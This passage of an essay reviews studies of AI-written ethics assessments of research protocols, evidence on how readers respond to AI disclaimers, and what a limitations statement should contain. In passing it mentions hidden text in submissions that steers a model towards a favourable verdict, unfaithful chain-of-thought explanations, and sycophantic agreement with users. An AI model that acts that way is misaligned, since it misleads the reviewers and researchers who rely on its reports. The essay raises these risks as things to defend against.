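| Reasons for not seeking consent | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Harm to the community | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Unfair selection of subjects | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Openness about methods | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The platforms' own rules | 1 | 1 | 1 |
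| Whether the methods fit the question | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Harm to the research team | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Environmental cost of AI | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether this is human subjects research | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Data security | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| How to share the findings | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Conflict of interest | 0 | 1 | 0 |

(The paper gives two sets of counts for sharing the findings. The counts here are the ones that fit its stated average of 7.6 issues per report.)

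All ten AI reports raised the three issues that the ethicists had in common. This agreement is less impressive because the ethicists and the models both received a list of common categories to consider. The list included privacy, vulnerable populations, and scientific validity, which covers much of the concern about biased data. Only the models were also told to note anything unclear or missing and to avoid generic comments.

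The two ethicists raised twelve distinct issues. The first raised five and the second ten, with three in common. The average AI report covered about six of the twelve, slightly more than the first ethicist and far fewer than the second. The ethicists differed so much that a single expert would be an unreliable standard. If the first had been the only human reviewer, seven of the second's issues would have been missing from the comparison or, where an AI report included them, would have looked like extra points.

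One ethicist asked whether the study involved human subjects, because the researchers would use public videos and have no direct contact with anyone. None of the ten AI reports included this question. It is one of the first a US committee must settle, since the answer determines whether the committee has to review the study. The university's ethics office had already approved the proposal as exempt. The models were instructed to write an ethical analysis of a study protocol, so their reports may have presupposed that the study needed one. Hey and colleagues suggest that more runs might have produced the question, or that models need to be prompted for it directly.

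The table also shows when it helps to run a model again. Each model mentioned the platforms' rules in one report out of five, so a researcher who asked for only one report would probably not have seen this issue, and several runs would have made it more likely to appear. More runs of Claude might not have helped with unfair selection, which it left out all five times. GPT-4o raised that issue every time, so a second model would have been more useful than a sixth report from Claude.

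Every AI report raised between six and nine issues, and both models averaged 7.6. Hey and colleagues suspect that the number depends more on the usual length of a model's output than on the proposal. The instructions also asked for 500 to 1,000 words. If they are right, a harmless survey and a dangerous drug trial could each get about eight concerns, which would mean false alarms for the survey and missed problems for the trial. Testing this would require proposals with very different levels of risk, and the study used only one proposal.

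Hey and colleagues found that the models raised many of the same issues as the experts. This is narrower than their conclusion that the models' analyses "approximate expert human feedback", because nobody scored whether each point was correct or important, or whether the suggested remedy would work. For example, two reports can both mention privacy when one describes how a child could be identified and the other only recommends storing data securely.

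The clearest example of generic advice comes from an older model. In *Exploring ethical considerations in medical research*, Mori, Watanabe and Kosugi (2025) asked ChatGPT-3.5 about invented studies, each described in 100 words or fewer, and two ethics experts discussed its answers. One study would take blood from 50 people with dementia and compare certain proteins with the results of memory and thinking tests. ChatGPT said participants must be told about any placebo, although the study involved no treatment. It also warned against recruiting only people from vulnerable groups, even though everyone in the study would have dementia. Its answer about a brain-imaging study of depression used nearly the same headings, often with the same wording. Mori and colleagues judge that the model offered limited ethical insight, but that its answers could still prompt reviewers to look again at a study.

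### How far the results apply to newer models

All of these results come from superseded models. ChatGPT-3.5, which Mori and colleagues used, is the oldest, and its mistakes are poor evidence of how a current model would perform. The comparison with the two ethicists and the British test of information sheets used models that were new in 2024 or early 2025. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 models date from 2025.

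Newer models will probably do better at extracting facts and checking rules. In the Japanese test, GPT-4o extracted aims and background much more reliably than GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1's score on regulation suggests that models that reason before answering have an advantage in checking rules. But progress is uneven. Amugongo and colleagues found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 comparable overall. GPT-4.1 did better on several questions, including the one about restrictions, but the tool that used it still missed most of the restrictions.

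*Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* tested more recent models in a neighbouring field. ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated 160 research abstracts. On overall quality, the models agreed well with one another but only moderately with human experts, and their ratings were much less reliable on subjective criteria. Rating an abstract is different from reviewing the ethics of a study, but the result is a reason for caution about treating agreement among three models as three independent votes, since they may all miss the same problems.

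### Why judgement has no answer key

Extracted facts, such as the number of participants, can be checked against the protocol. Rule checks can also be marked right or wrong where the rule is clear. Judgments of acceptability depend on how reviewers interpret words like "reasonable", so two careful reviewers can agree on every fact and still reach different decisions. One may accept a painful test because it could lead to a treatment, while the other thinks it is too much to ask of people who will not benefit themselves.

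Later events don't settle such disagreements either. If nobody gets hurt in an approved study, the risk may still have been too high, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely has still taken an unacceptable risk. If a committee rejects a study, nobody learns what would have happened. And some wrongs, such as misleading participants about a study's purpose, may cause no injury that anyone could record.

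Ding and colleagues tested the part of their system that imitates a full committee. Several copies of a model act as reviewers with different expertise, such as medicine, law and ethics. Another plays the researcher and answers their concerns, and a simulated secretary writes the final report. Senior ethics experts invented ten proposals with deliberately difficult conflicts, and ethics experts compared the system's reports with those of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Ding and colleagues gave no numerical scores for this task because, they argued, such deliberation has no objective measure.

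That is a reasonable decision, but readers have to rely on the experts' impressions. Because the researcher is simulated, a reviewer can also mark a concern as provisionally resolved based on a reply the real researcher never gave. The simulated reply might include extra safeguards that the research team can't afford or never intended to provide.

Grohmann had no answer key, so she planted the problems herself. This works for obvious abuses but not for hard cases, where experts disagree about whether there is a problem.

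### What agreement with past decisions shows

Past committee decisions are the most convenient standard for judging AI-written assessments because every institution has them, but they also include the committees' oversights. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* cites a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 protocol reviews by 20 committee panels at ten large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to consent documents in 88% of cases, but half of the reviews did not compare risks with benefits. Of the reviews of studies with more than minimal risk, 21% did not address ways to reduce that risk.

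If developers used those 104 reviews to score a model, it would do well by editing consent forms and often ignoring the balance of risks and benefits. A better model that weighed risks against benefits every time would appear to raise false alarms in half the cases. Some other panels also seem to emphasize consent forms. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* reports that consent received much more attention than other criteria in some of the studies it covers.

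High agreement can also come from guessing the most common answer. In the English exercise on sleep boxes for newborns, 15 of the 20 committees gave a provisional opinion. A program that always gave a provisional opinion would have agreed with 75% of them without reading the protocol. Any reported agreement between a model and a committee should be compared with this kind of baseline. The figures for rejected studies matter most, because rejections are usually few and a model can miss all of them with little effect on its overall score.

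Agreement with past decisions shows that a model has learned what a particular committee tends to ask for. Researchers can use such a model to fix a consent form before submitting it. It can also help the committee treat similar studies alike, which is why Porsdam Mann and colleagues want their model to flag departures from precedent. But a departure may be a mistake or may correct earlier mistakes, and a model trained only on the precedents can't be used to distinguish the two.

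A fairer test would collect every point that human reviewers and models raised about a set of real protocols. Researchers would remove any sign of who or what wrote each point, then ask separate experts which points are valid and how serious they are. This would give a miss rate for the human reviewers as well as the models, and it would stop a missed typing error from counting as much as a missed danger to participants. The experts would still disagree about some points, and the researchers could report those separately instead of including them in a single score. The test would also miss any problem that neither the reviewers nor the models noticed, so the true miss rates would be at least somewhat higher than the measured ones.

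## How do readers interpret disclaimers on AI-written advice?

No published experiment appears to have tested how ethics committee members, or researchers preparing an application, respond to a warning on an AI-written assessment. Ethics experts have judged AI-written reports in a few studies, such as the one by Mori and colleagues, but none of these studies varied the warning to measure its effect on their judgement. The experiments that do test warnings used other readers, mostly people recruited online, who solved logic puzzles, rated short texts or considered moral dilemmas, so we can only infer how ethics committees would respond. Committee members know more about their subject than these participants did and discuss each study before deciding, but they have less time per page.

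A warning is useful only if readers notice it, understand what it refers to, believe that it applies to the text they are reading, and then act differently. Most experiments measure only one or two of these steps, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the next. For example, a reader can believe that AI makes mistakes and still accept every finding in a report.

### Noticing the warning

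Readers can overlook even a simple label. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) gave 1,851 US residents a moral dilemma and a short piece of advice written by ChatGPT. They told some participants that the adviser was an AI chatbot and others that it was a "moral advisor". Afterwards, only 767 participants (41%) could correctly identify both the adviser and its advice. Some of the rest may have remembered the source but forgotten the advice, so the figure doesn't show how many missed the label. Participants also earned only $1.25 for about five minutes' work, so they had less reason to read closely than a committee member does.

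Moving a disclaimer or printing it in bold may not help much. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) collected 378 ratings of short texts from 52 respondents, most of them young and highly educated. The texts had no disclaimer, a plain or bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. Respondents rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them from 1 to 5. The average was 3.40 for the bold version and 3.12 for texts with no disclaimer, and placement had no statistically significant effect.

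Respondents reported moderate influence (a score of 3.12) from a disclaimer that wasn't there, so ratings like these can't show whether anyone noticed the real ones. Todkar suggests that readers of the AI texts ignored the top banner out of habit, but they may equally have read it and found it unhelpful. The data also don't support the claim in the paper's subtitle that disclaimers create overconfidence.

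Repetition is probably a bigger problem for committees than placement. A member of an English committee, which considers about six studies a month, would see a standard disclaimer about 70 times a year. People tend to respond less to a signal as they repeatedly meet it without consequence, which psychologists call habituation. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, expect the effect of a fixed disclaimer on AI advice to fade for this reason. They could not test this because each participant answered only four questions.

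User complaints are consistent with this. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings shown during chatbot conversations. Thirteen participants described warnings as excessive, repetitive, badly timed or distracting, and thirteen described at least one as false, irrelevant, overcautious or inconsistent. Six participants made both kinds of complaint. A reader who has seen several irrelevant warnings has a reason to skip the next one, though these participants did not necessarily stop reading them.

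### Understanding what it refers to

The most common warning, that AI can make mistakes, is easy to understand, but most people already know it. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and most believed that it at least sometimes gets facts wrong and makes things up. Respondents also marked the words they found helpful or unhelpful in sample messages. They disliked general warnings about mistakes and preferred advice to check the results. These preferences suggest that readers want something they can use, though they don't show which message would change readers' behaviour.

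A general warning does not show readers where the mistake might be. One participant in *Safety Nudges* wrote, "I wish this would highlight what part is a hallucination." Developers have tried to do this by marking the parts of a text where the model's uncertainty is high, but readers can easily misunderstand the marks.

Bo and colleagues highlighted words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability when it wrote its advice. Words below about 37% appeared in red, and words between about 37% and 61% in pink. A low probability can mean that the model is close to guessing a fact, but it can also mean that several words would do equally well. If the model could have written either "risk" or "danger", the word it chose may appear in red even though the sentence is correct. A false statement in predictable wording would not be highlighted. The participants knew that the colours meant uncertainty,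 but not how the researchers had calculated it.

Uncertainty marks can also make readers less careful about the text around them. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment comparing marks on individual tokens, marks on the relations a text asserts between things, and a single rating for the whole answer. Marks on tokens made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at detecting its errors. Marks on relations led people to click fewer links, search the web less, and report relying more on the AI and its statements of uncertainty.

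A possible explanation is that readers assume the software has checked any passage without a disclaimer. If committee members do the same, marking an assessment's comments on recruitment as uncertain could make them less likely to check its comments on data storage.

These experiments don't cover problems that an ethics assessment misses. A reader who learns that an assessment "may be wrong" will probably doubt the points it raises, which helps with false alarms. But to find a missed problem, readers have to go back to the protocol, and a general warning may not prompt them to do so.

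### Believing that it applies

Readers who understand a warning may not trust the text any less. *Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments on scientific information written by AI. In the third, a basic disclaimer had no effect compared with no disclaimer. But disclaimers describing the AI's limitations made readers rate the text as more credible, as did those describing its strengths.

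Admitting a weakness may make a source seem honest, and one of Todkar's respondents gave roughly that reason for trusting an AI text more. But praise for the AI had a similar effect in the larger study, so readers may have responded well to getting more information. In either case, developers can't assume that a longer account of an assessment's limits will make readers more cautious.

Labelling advice as AI-written doesn't reliably stop it from influencing readers. Krügel and colleagues tested this with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, the participant can switch it to a track where it will kill one person instead. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge. Advice for or against sacrificing one person shifted participants' judgements in both versions and reversed the majority view in the bridge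 version.

The advice had almost the same effect whether participants knew it came from ChatGPT or believed it came from a moral adviser. The ChatGPT label may have weakened the effect slightly in the bridge version (p = 0.054, just short of statistical significance), but there was no sign of this in the other version (p = 0.62). These results cover only the 767 people who correctly identified the adviser and the advice, so inattention can't explain them.

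Participants also underestimated how much the advice influenced them. Eighty per cent said they would have made the same judgement without it, yet the judgements they said they would have made still depended on which advice they had received. Only 67% thought the other participants would have judged the same way without the advice. A committee member who sincerely reports that an AI-written assessment made no difference may therefore be mistaken.

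Two later papers found similar patterns. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two studies with 1,925 people in total and found that advice from ChatGPT affected decisions much as expert advice did. Some decisions, especially those based on negative emotions, were harder to influence. *Robots in the moral loop* tested military cadets, whose profession trains people for difficult decisions. After an adviser recommended the option that would minimise deaths, the cadets' median support for it rose from 2 to 3 on a five-point scale. The effect size was the same for human and robot advisers (r = 0.58).

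These experiments used stylised dilemmas. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on the two best-known ones moved towards saving the greater number from one version to the next. If ethics assessments change in the same way, a software update could steer a committee in a new direction while the disclaimer stayed the same.

In one recent experiment, a label did make AI advice less attractive. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and compared his advice with GPT-4's. They divided 642 people into three groups:

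| What participants saw | Share of choices that favoured AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 53.7% |

The label reduced how often readers chose the AI advice by about seven percentage points. The larger gap between the first two rows is harder to interpret because the first group chose which kind of adviser they would prefer, while the others chose which text was more useful. Meincke and colleagues had also run a pilot that included 17 ethics experts, among them academics and clergy. The 11 who compared unlabelled pairs chose the AI advice 55.5% of the time, but the sample was too small to distinguish this from an even split. These experts are the closest match to committee members in these experiments, but none of them took part in the test of labels.

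The results of Meincke and colleagues are compatible with those of Krügel and colleagues, because the two teams measured different things. A label can make people rate a text lower in a side-by-side comparison, but the text can still influence them when they read it on its own. A committee that receives a single AI-written assessment is closer to reading a text on its own. The assessment may also look thorough beside the accompanying human comments. Fukataki and colleagues note that some reviewers on Japanese committees write as little as "no issues".

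Wording inside the advice seems to work better than a label, provided that it varies with the model's confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with how often those answers were right. When they selected explanations that expressed doubt only when the model's confidence was low, readers' confidence followed accuracy more closely for all three models tested, and readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

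Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found that the way an AI words its doubt can affect how people use its answers. In their experiment, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

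Both results depend on expressed doubt matching the real chance of error, and language models don't reliably achieve this on their own. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that the models of the time systematically failed to convey their uncertainty, which encouraged people to rely on wrong answers. Better models won't fully solve this for ethics assessments, because judgements of acceptability have no answer key to check a model's confidence against.

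### Acting on it

Bo and colleagues provide the best evidence that a simple disclaimer can change behaviour. They gave 400 online workers two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and two photographs of jars whose contents the workers had to estimate. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again, with a bonus for correct answers. The advice on the logic questions was right about half the time.

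One group saw plain advice. Another saw the same advice with a fixed disclaimer that they should verify the information and adapt it to their problem, because the AI might lack context. A third group saw the uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth got an argument that only implied the answer. The table shows how often participants switched to the AI's answer on the logic questions when it differed from their own. The ratio is the rate of following correct advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice, so 1 means people couldn't tell the two apart.

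| Form of the advice | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Fixed disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer implied | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Only the disclaimer improved the ratio by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.04). This is encouraging for a measure that is so easy to add, but the evidence is weak. The researchers made many comparisons, participants' final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and the disclaimer did not improve the ratio for the jars.

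Several features of the experiment also favoured the disclaimer. Participants had already committed to their own answer, so they could fall back on it when the warning made them doubt the AI, whereas a committee member who reads the assessment before the protocol has no answer to fall back on. Participants also saw the warning only a few times. Because the researchers asked them not to consult other sources, the experiment measured whether they discounted the advice, not whether they verified it.

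People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had used the advice well. On the logic questions, it rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the AI than after they had made the right choice. The disclaimer also helped a little here, since people who were shown it gained less confidence after following wrong advice than after following correct advice.

Making people acknowledge a warning doesn't guarantee that they will act on it. In an experiment from *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 669 people could edit an AI-written paragraph that expressed their opinions. Most of them had to click through a pop-up before editing the paragraph and again before choosing between versions. Some pop-ups specifically warned that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme.

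Without a warning, 23.1% of the writers edited the paragraph and 57.8% preferred the AI's version to their own. None of the warnings reliably changed either figure. The writers may have considered the warning, reread the paragraph and reasonably decided that it was fine. But the result suggests that ethics offices may not be able to solve the problem with a tick box.

In a survey by Kelley and colleagues, about 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they check generative AI's output at least some of the time, for example against other online sources. This behavior was self-reported rather than observed, and "some of the time" could mean once a month.

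### When a warning works too well

A warning can also do harm if it makes readers doubt good advice as well as bad. In the table above, highlighting uncertain words reduced how often people followed wrong advice from 56% to 38%, but it also reduced how often they followed correct advice from 66% to 52%. The second drop could be due to chance (p = 0.1). The evidence is stronger for the jars, where highlighting reduced the share of people who almost fully adopted a helpful estimate from 47% to 30% (p = 0.02). People who saw the highlights also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

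In ethics review, the correct advice that readers discard may concern a real danger to participants. EthicAlly, for example, flagged a surgeon's conflict of interest. A committee member who had just read a strongly worded warning about AI errors might dismiss that point as another mistake, leaving patients at risk. Looking into a false alarm usually takes the committee a few minutes. A warning that made members ignore real problems as well as false alarms could therefore be worse than no warning.

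Removing doubtful findings automatically would have the same drawback. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes between estimating how often a model is wrong and identifying which of its answers are wrong. Models are much better at the first. A model would have to discard more than half of its valid answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding its lowest-confidence answers. If an assessment raised 100 points, 75 of them valid, this filtering would remove at least 38 real concerns along with most of the false ones.

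The figure comes from factual questions, and the loss could be larger or smaller for ethical ones. But it shows why a general instruction to be sceptical is hard to follow well. If the model can't separate its good answers from its bad ones, a reader with only a disclaimer will struggle to do so.

Many readers are also wary of AI advice before they read it. In the study by Meincke and colleagues, 72.6% of the choices participants made before seeing any advice favoured a human expert. A stronger warning may confirm such readers' prejudice, while colleagues who trust the tool ignore it. An average across the whole committee would hide both effects.

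### What disclosure does to the people involved

Disclosing AI use affects how readers see the person who used it, as well as the text. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI in their work. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) describe a similar "AI penalty" for messages that AI wrote or helped write.

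This penalty applies only partly to a tool. People may trust a colleague less because they think she cut corners or handed over work that was hers to do, but nobody expects effort from software. The penalty matters more for the people who use the tool. A review office that admits to drafting its feedback with AI may lose some of its applicants' trust, which gives offices a reason to stay silent. However, Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use.

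Meincke and colleagues suggest avoiding the penalty by letting people consider the arguments before they learn where the advice came from. They acknowledge that this raises questions about manipulation. In ethics review, it would also delay information that members need from the start, because people and models are likely to overlook different things, and knowing which one wrote an assessment helps members decide what to look for.

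Disclosure can also change how advisers behave. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which participants guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this conflict of interest, they exaggerated more than when they could hide it. Participants discounted the advice after disclosure, but not by enough, and their guesses were worse than when they didn't know about the conflict.

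Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Disclosure may have made them feel it was fair to mislead someone who had been warned, and they may have exaggerated to compensate for people discounting their advice. Neither explanation obviously applies to a language model, which earns no fee and has no conscience, but both could apply to the people who build or use one. A developer might release a tool with known faults because the disclaimer tells users to check everything, and a researcher might prepare an application less carefully because the attached assessment is marked as fallible. Nobody appears to have tested either case.

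The behaviour of the people who received the advice applies more directly to AI disclaimers. They knew about a specific bias, had a reason to correct for it, and still corrected too little. Readers of an AI disclaimer usually know less, because they don't learn from it which way the text is likely to be wrong or by how much.

### Protecting the provider and helping the reader

A disclaimer can benefit the company or university that provides an AI tool even if it doesn't change what readers of the tool's output believe or do. It creates a record that the provider warned users, which may be useful in a dispute over who should bear the cost of an error. How much legal protection it gives depends on the law and the circumstances.

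The pop-up experiment shows that a warning can serve one of these two purposes without serving the other. Such a pop-up would serve the provider's purposes, because the provider could prove that every user had clicked on the warning twice, but users would edit no more of the text than if they had never seen it.

A general disclaimer that covers every possible error suits the provider best, but a committee member gets more help from a specific one, such as a statement that the model never received the consent form. The provider may be reluctant to include a specific disclaimer because it records a known gap, and a user who was harmed could ask why the tool assessed the study at all.

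## What should the limitations statement in an AI-written assessment say?

A limitations statement is more specific than a disclaimer. It lists the documents the model never received, the claims nobody has checked, and where the model tends to make mistakes. Each sentence should give readers something to do, such as reading a document the model didn't have or phoning a school to check a claim.

Suppose a university team wants to find out whether a mood-tracking app helps pupils aged 15 to 17 notice early signs of depression. About 200 pupils at four schools would rate their mood twice a day for eight weeks and could add diary entries. The team uploads the protocol and the pupils' information sheet to an AI tool and asks for an ethics assessment. The protocol mentions a letter to parents and a procedure for helping pupils in distress, but the team uploads neither. Both the study and the sample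 wording for it below are invented.

### What the model did not receive

A model can write confidently about a document it has only seen mentioned, as EthicAlly did with the surgeon's consent form. In the mood study, a model might approve the distress procedure just because the protocol refers to one. The statement could read: "The model received the protocol and the pupil information sheet. It did not receive the letter to parents or the distress procedure. A reviewer should read both before accepting any comment on consent or safety."

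This list should show what reached the model, which may be less than the user uploaded. A long document can exceed the tool's text limit, and a scanned page may reach the model as an image it can't read properly. If the software lists only file names, readers will assume the model had everything in those files.

Local conditions are harder to list because they may not appear in any document. In *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), the World Health Organization (WHO) points out that committees in different regions use different languages, principles and precedents, and that a model may not take account of local institutions and culture. EthicAlly users choose a country, which helps with national law but doesn't show whether a school has a counsellor or whether classmates would tease a pupil for using a mood app. The statement could read: "The model had no information about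 the four schools. Reviewers should ask each school who would help a distressed pupil, and how quickly, including at weekends."

The model may also apply a rule that has changed since its training ended. The European Commission launched its *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* in 2024 and has since revised them twice, most recently in May 2026, according to its notice *Updated guidance on generative AI in research*. A model trained between two versions could give outdated advice without any sign that a newer version exists.

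Retrieving policies from a collection helps only if someone keeps the collection up to date, so the statement should give the date of the rules: "The model used the university's policy on research in schools, dated March 2024. Readers should check for a newer version before relying on comments about parental permission." If the tool supplied no policy, the statement should state that any rule in the assessment came from the model's general training and that nobody has confirmed it.

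### What nobody has checked

The European Commission warns that models can invent plausible citations, and that a model's summary of a paper can be wrong even if the citation is correct. Software can often confirm that each cited document exists, but a person should confirm that it supports the point. A note beside a citation in the mood study could read, "This guideline exists, but nobody has checked whether it covers 16-year-olds. The reviewer should find the passage before quoting it to the researchers."

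If an assessment doesn't mention a topic, such as data sharing, readers may also assume that the model checked for problems and found none. But the prompt may not have covered that topic, or the model may have overlooked it.

A model may omit an issue even though it can discuss it. Grohmann describes tests by Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan in which language models sometimes missed crucial issues but could generally deal with them when asked a more specific question, such as how to design the consent form. The tests included older models such as GPT-3.5, so these omissions may be less common now, but the finding shows why the content of the prompt matters.

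Listing the topics that the prompt left out would help more than a warning that silence isn't approval, which would be accurate but apply to every report. For example, the statement could read: "The prompt did not ask who at the app company can read diary entries, or what support pupils will have after the eight weeks. Look for both in the protocol." For topics that the prompt included, the wording should be "no concern raised" instead of "no problem found", because software can record that the prompt contained a question but can't confirm that the model dealt with it properly.

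### How to read repeated runs, long lists and scores

Two reports from the same model can look much alike and still differ on an important issue. Hey and colleagues compared the wording of the five reports from each of their two models. They used two measures that run from 0 to 1:

- Jaccard similarity is the number of different words that appear in both reports, divided by the number that appear in either. Pairs of reports scored between 0.28 and 0.40.
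- TF-IDF cosine similarity compares how often the reports use each word and gives more weight to distinctive words. Pairs scored between 0.74 and 0.83.

Hey and colleagues interpret these scores as a sign of varied vocabulary with similar meaning. Yet only one of Claude's five reports mentioned possible harm to the research team. A reader who skimmed two of the reports could easily think they were interchangeable.

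The statement should give the number of runs and show which issues appeared in only some of them: "The model assessed this study five times. Two of the reports raised the concern that teachers would recruit their own pupils. Whether this concern is valid depends on the protocol, not on how many reports raised it." Frequency only shows how likely the model is to raise a concern. If the model ran only once, the statement should say so and suggest either running it again or asking a committee member to list concerns before reading the report.

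The number of issues is also a poor guide to risk. As Hey and colleagues note, a high-quality ethics review could list no issues if a study raised none worth mentioning. The statement could read: "The prompt asked for 500 to 1,000 words, which may affect how many issues appear. Start with the issue that could do a pupil the most harm." In the mood study, that issue might be the lack of a quick response to a pupil who writes about self-harm, and it could be sixth on the list, after five comments about wording.

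A risk score looks more precise than a list, but developers would have to show that higher scores go with greater risk and that the same study gets similar scores from one run to the next. Grohmann reports neither for EthicAlly's five-point scale. A warning could read: "Nobody has tested what a 3 on this scale means. Do not use it to decide whether the study needs full review." But a busy reader can remember the number or copy it into the minutes without the warning, so it would be safer to leave the score out until someone has tested it.

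### What the tests did not cover

A tool's results on one kind of study may not apply to another. WHO cites a study by Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan of four language models not designed specifically for ethics review. With suitable prompts, the models gave appropriate information about informed consent. They did less well at judging whether a placebo group was suitable, identifying risks to participants and suggesting ways to reduce those risks.

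That pattern would be a serious weakness in the mood study. Committee members can easily check an information sheet, but they may need help to anticipate how an app could harm a depressed teenager. If the model is good at the first task and poor at the second, its assessment may look thorough but omit the main danger.

Developers should describe what they tested, and the statement should list any mismatch between those tests and the study under review. For example: "The developer tested this version on drug trials with adults, in English. The developer has no results for studies in schools. A member who knows adolescent mental health should read the protocol before reading this assessment." A user who submits a proposal in Polish should also know if nobody has tested the tool in Polish.

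Test results are specific to the versions of the model and prompt tested, so the statement should give both versions and the date of the assessment.

The European Commission also warns that a submission may contain text, sometimes invisible to human readers, that steers the model towards a favourable assessment, so the statement should disclose whether anyone checked for such text.

### Who can supply the information

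Most of this information comes from the software's records or from people who know the tool or the study site.

| Information | Who can supply it |
|---|---|
| Documents that reached the model | The developer, by having the software record the text it sends |
| Local law, culture and site conditions | The institution, with help from the researchers and the site |
| Date of the rules | The developer for the model's training date, the institution for its own policies |
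| Status of each citation | The software for whether the document exists, the institution's staff for whether it supports the point |
| Number of runs, and the issues in each | The software can count runs, but a person may need to match issues that the reports word differently |
| Topics and length that the prompt requested | The developer, or the institution if its staff edit the prompt |
| Evidence for any score | The developer, after testing |
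| Performance by type of study and language | The developer for general tests, the institution for tests on its own protocols |
| Check for text that steers the model | The developer or the institution, depending on who processes the uploads |

The institution has to do some of this work even if it buys a finished product. A company that sells a tool to 100 universities can't know whether a particular school has a counsellor, and it may not know that a university changed its policy last month.

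The model can help with one part of the statement by identifying documents that the protocol refers to but the model can't find, or questions that the protocol doesn't answer. A reader can check either claim against the protocol in a minute or two. The model shouldn't be the only source for anything in the table.

### Why a model's account of itself is weak evidence

Grohmann takes a more favourable view of self-assessment. She writes that models like Claude can recognise their own limitations and anticipate how they might fail, whether or not this counts as self-knowledge.

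The disclaimer that Claude drafted for EthicAlly doesn't provide much support for Grohmann's view, because it left out the specific limits that she identified herself. But she had asked for a single paragraph about ethics advice from language models in general. A more specific request might have produced a better answer, but someone would still have had to check it.

Some models show a series of reasoning steps, known as a chain of thought, before or alongside their answer. Grohmann cites 2025 research by Anthropic and by Chen and colleagues which found that these steps do not always accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

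A model generates its explanation in the same way as the rest of its output, so the explanation may not describe the calculations behind the answer. In the mood study, a model could write that it had compared the consent plan with the national rules on research in schools, even if those rules were not in its prompt. The software's record of what it sent to the model is better evidence than the model's own account of what it did.

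A model's statement that it is "90% confident" is informative only if claims it makes with that confidence are right about nine times in ten. This is hard to establish for claims such as "the risks to pupils are reasonable", because there is no established correct answer to check them against.

The user's wording can also affect the reply. The European Commission warns that models may align their answers with what the user seems to believe or prefer, a tendency called sycophancy. A researcher who asks, "The recruitment plan is fine, isn't it?" may get agreement that a neutral question would not have produced. For the same reason, a model asked whether it is sure may change a correct answer or repeat a wrong one, so asking is a poor way to check its work.

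A model's training data also can't include the results of tests that people ran on it after training. Unless someone gives the model those results, any error rate it writes for itself is a guess or comes from reports about other models.

These problems make a model's claims of completeness less useful than its reports of gaps. If a model reports that it could not find the distress procedure, the reader can look for it and will lose little if the model was wrong. If the model reports that the protocol has no other gaps, the reader would have to check the whole protocol to confirm this. A limitations statement can include the gaps a model reports, labelled as coming from the model, but should leave out claims of completeness.

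### Model cards and recent guidance

Developers already have a standard way to document a model, called a model card. The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) describes it as a structured report on the model's technical characteristics, test results and intended uses, and on how the developers assessed performance. A model card could supply the information about testing in a limitations statement. It can't include the fact that the mood study's distress procedure was missing, because the developer writes the card before anyone submits the study.

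The MRCT Center, a US organisation that works on clinical trial policy, wrote its framework with WCG to help committees review studies that use AI on participants. If a protocol gives too little detail about the AI system, the framework advises committees to ask about its stage of development, intended use and validation. It also advises them to find out whether the system is fixed or will keep changing, and what changes would require another review.

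A committee could put the same questions to the developer of its own assessment tool. It would be odd to demand evidence of validation from a researcher and then assess the application with a tool that had none. The MRCT Center recognises that information about proprietary systems may be incomplete. If a developer refuses to answer, the limitations statement should include a sentence such as "The developer has not disclosed how it tested this version."

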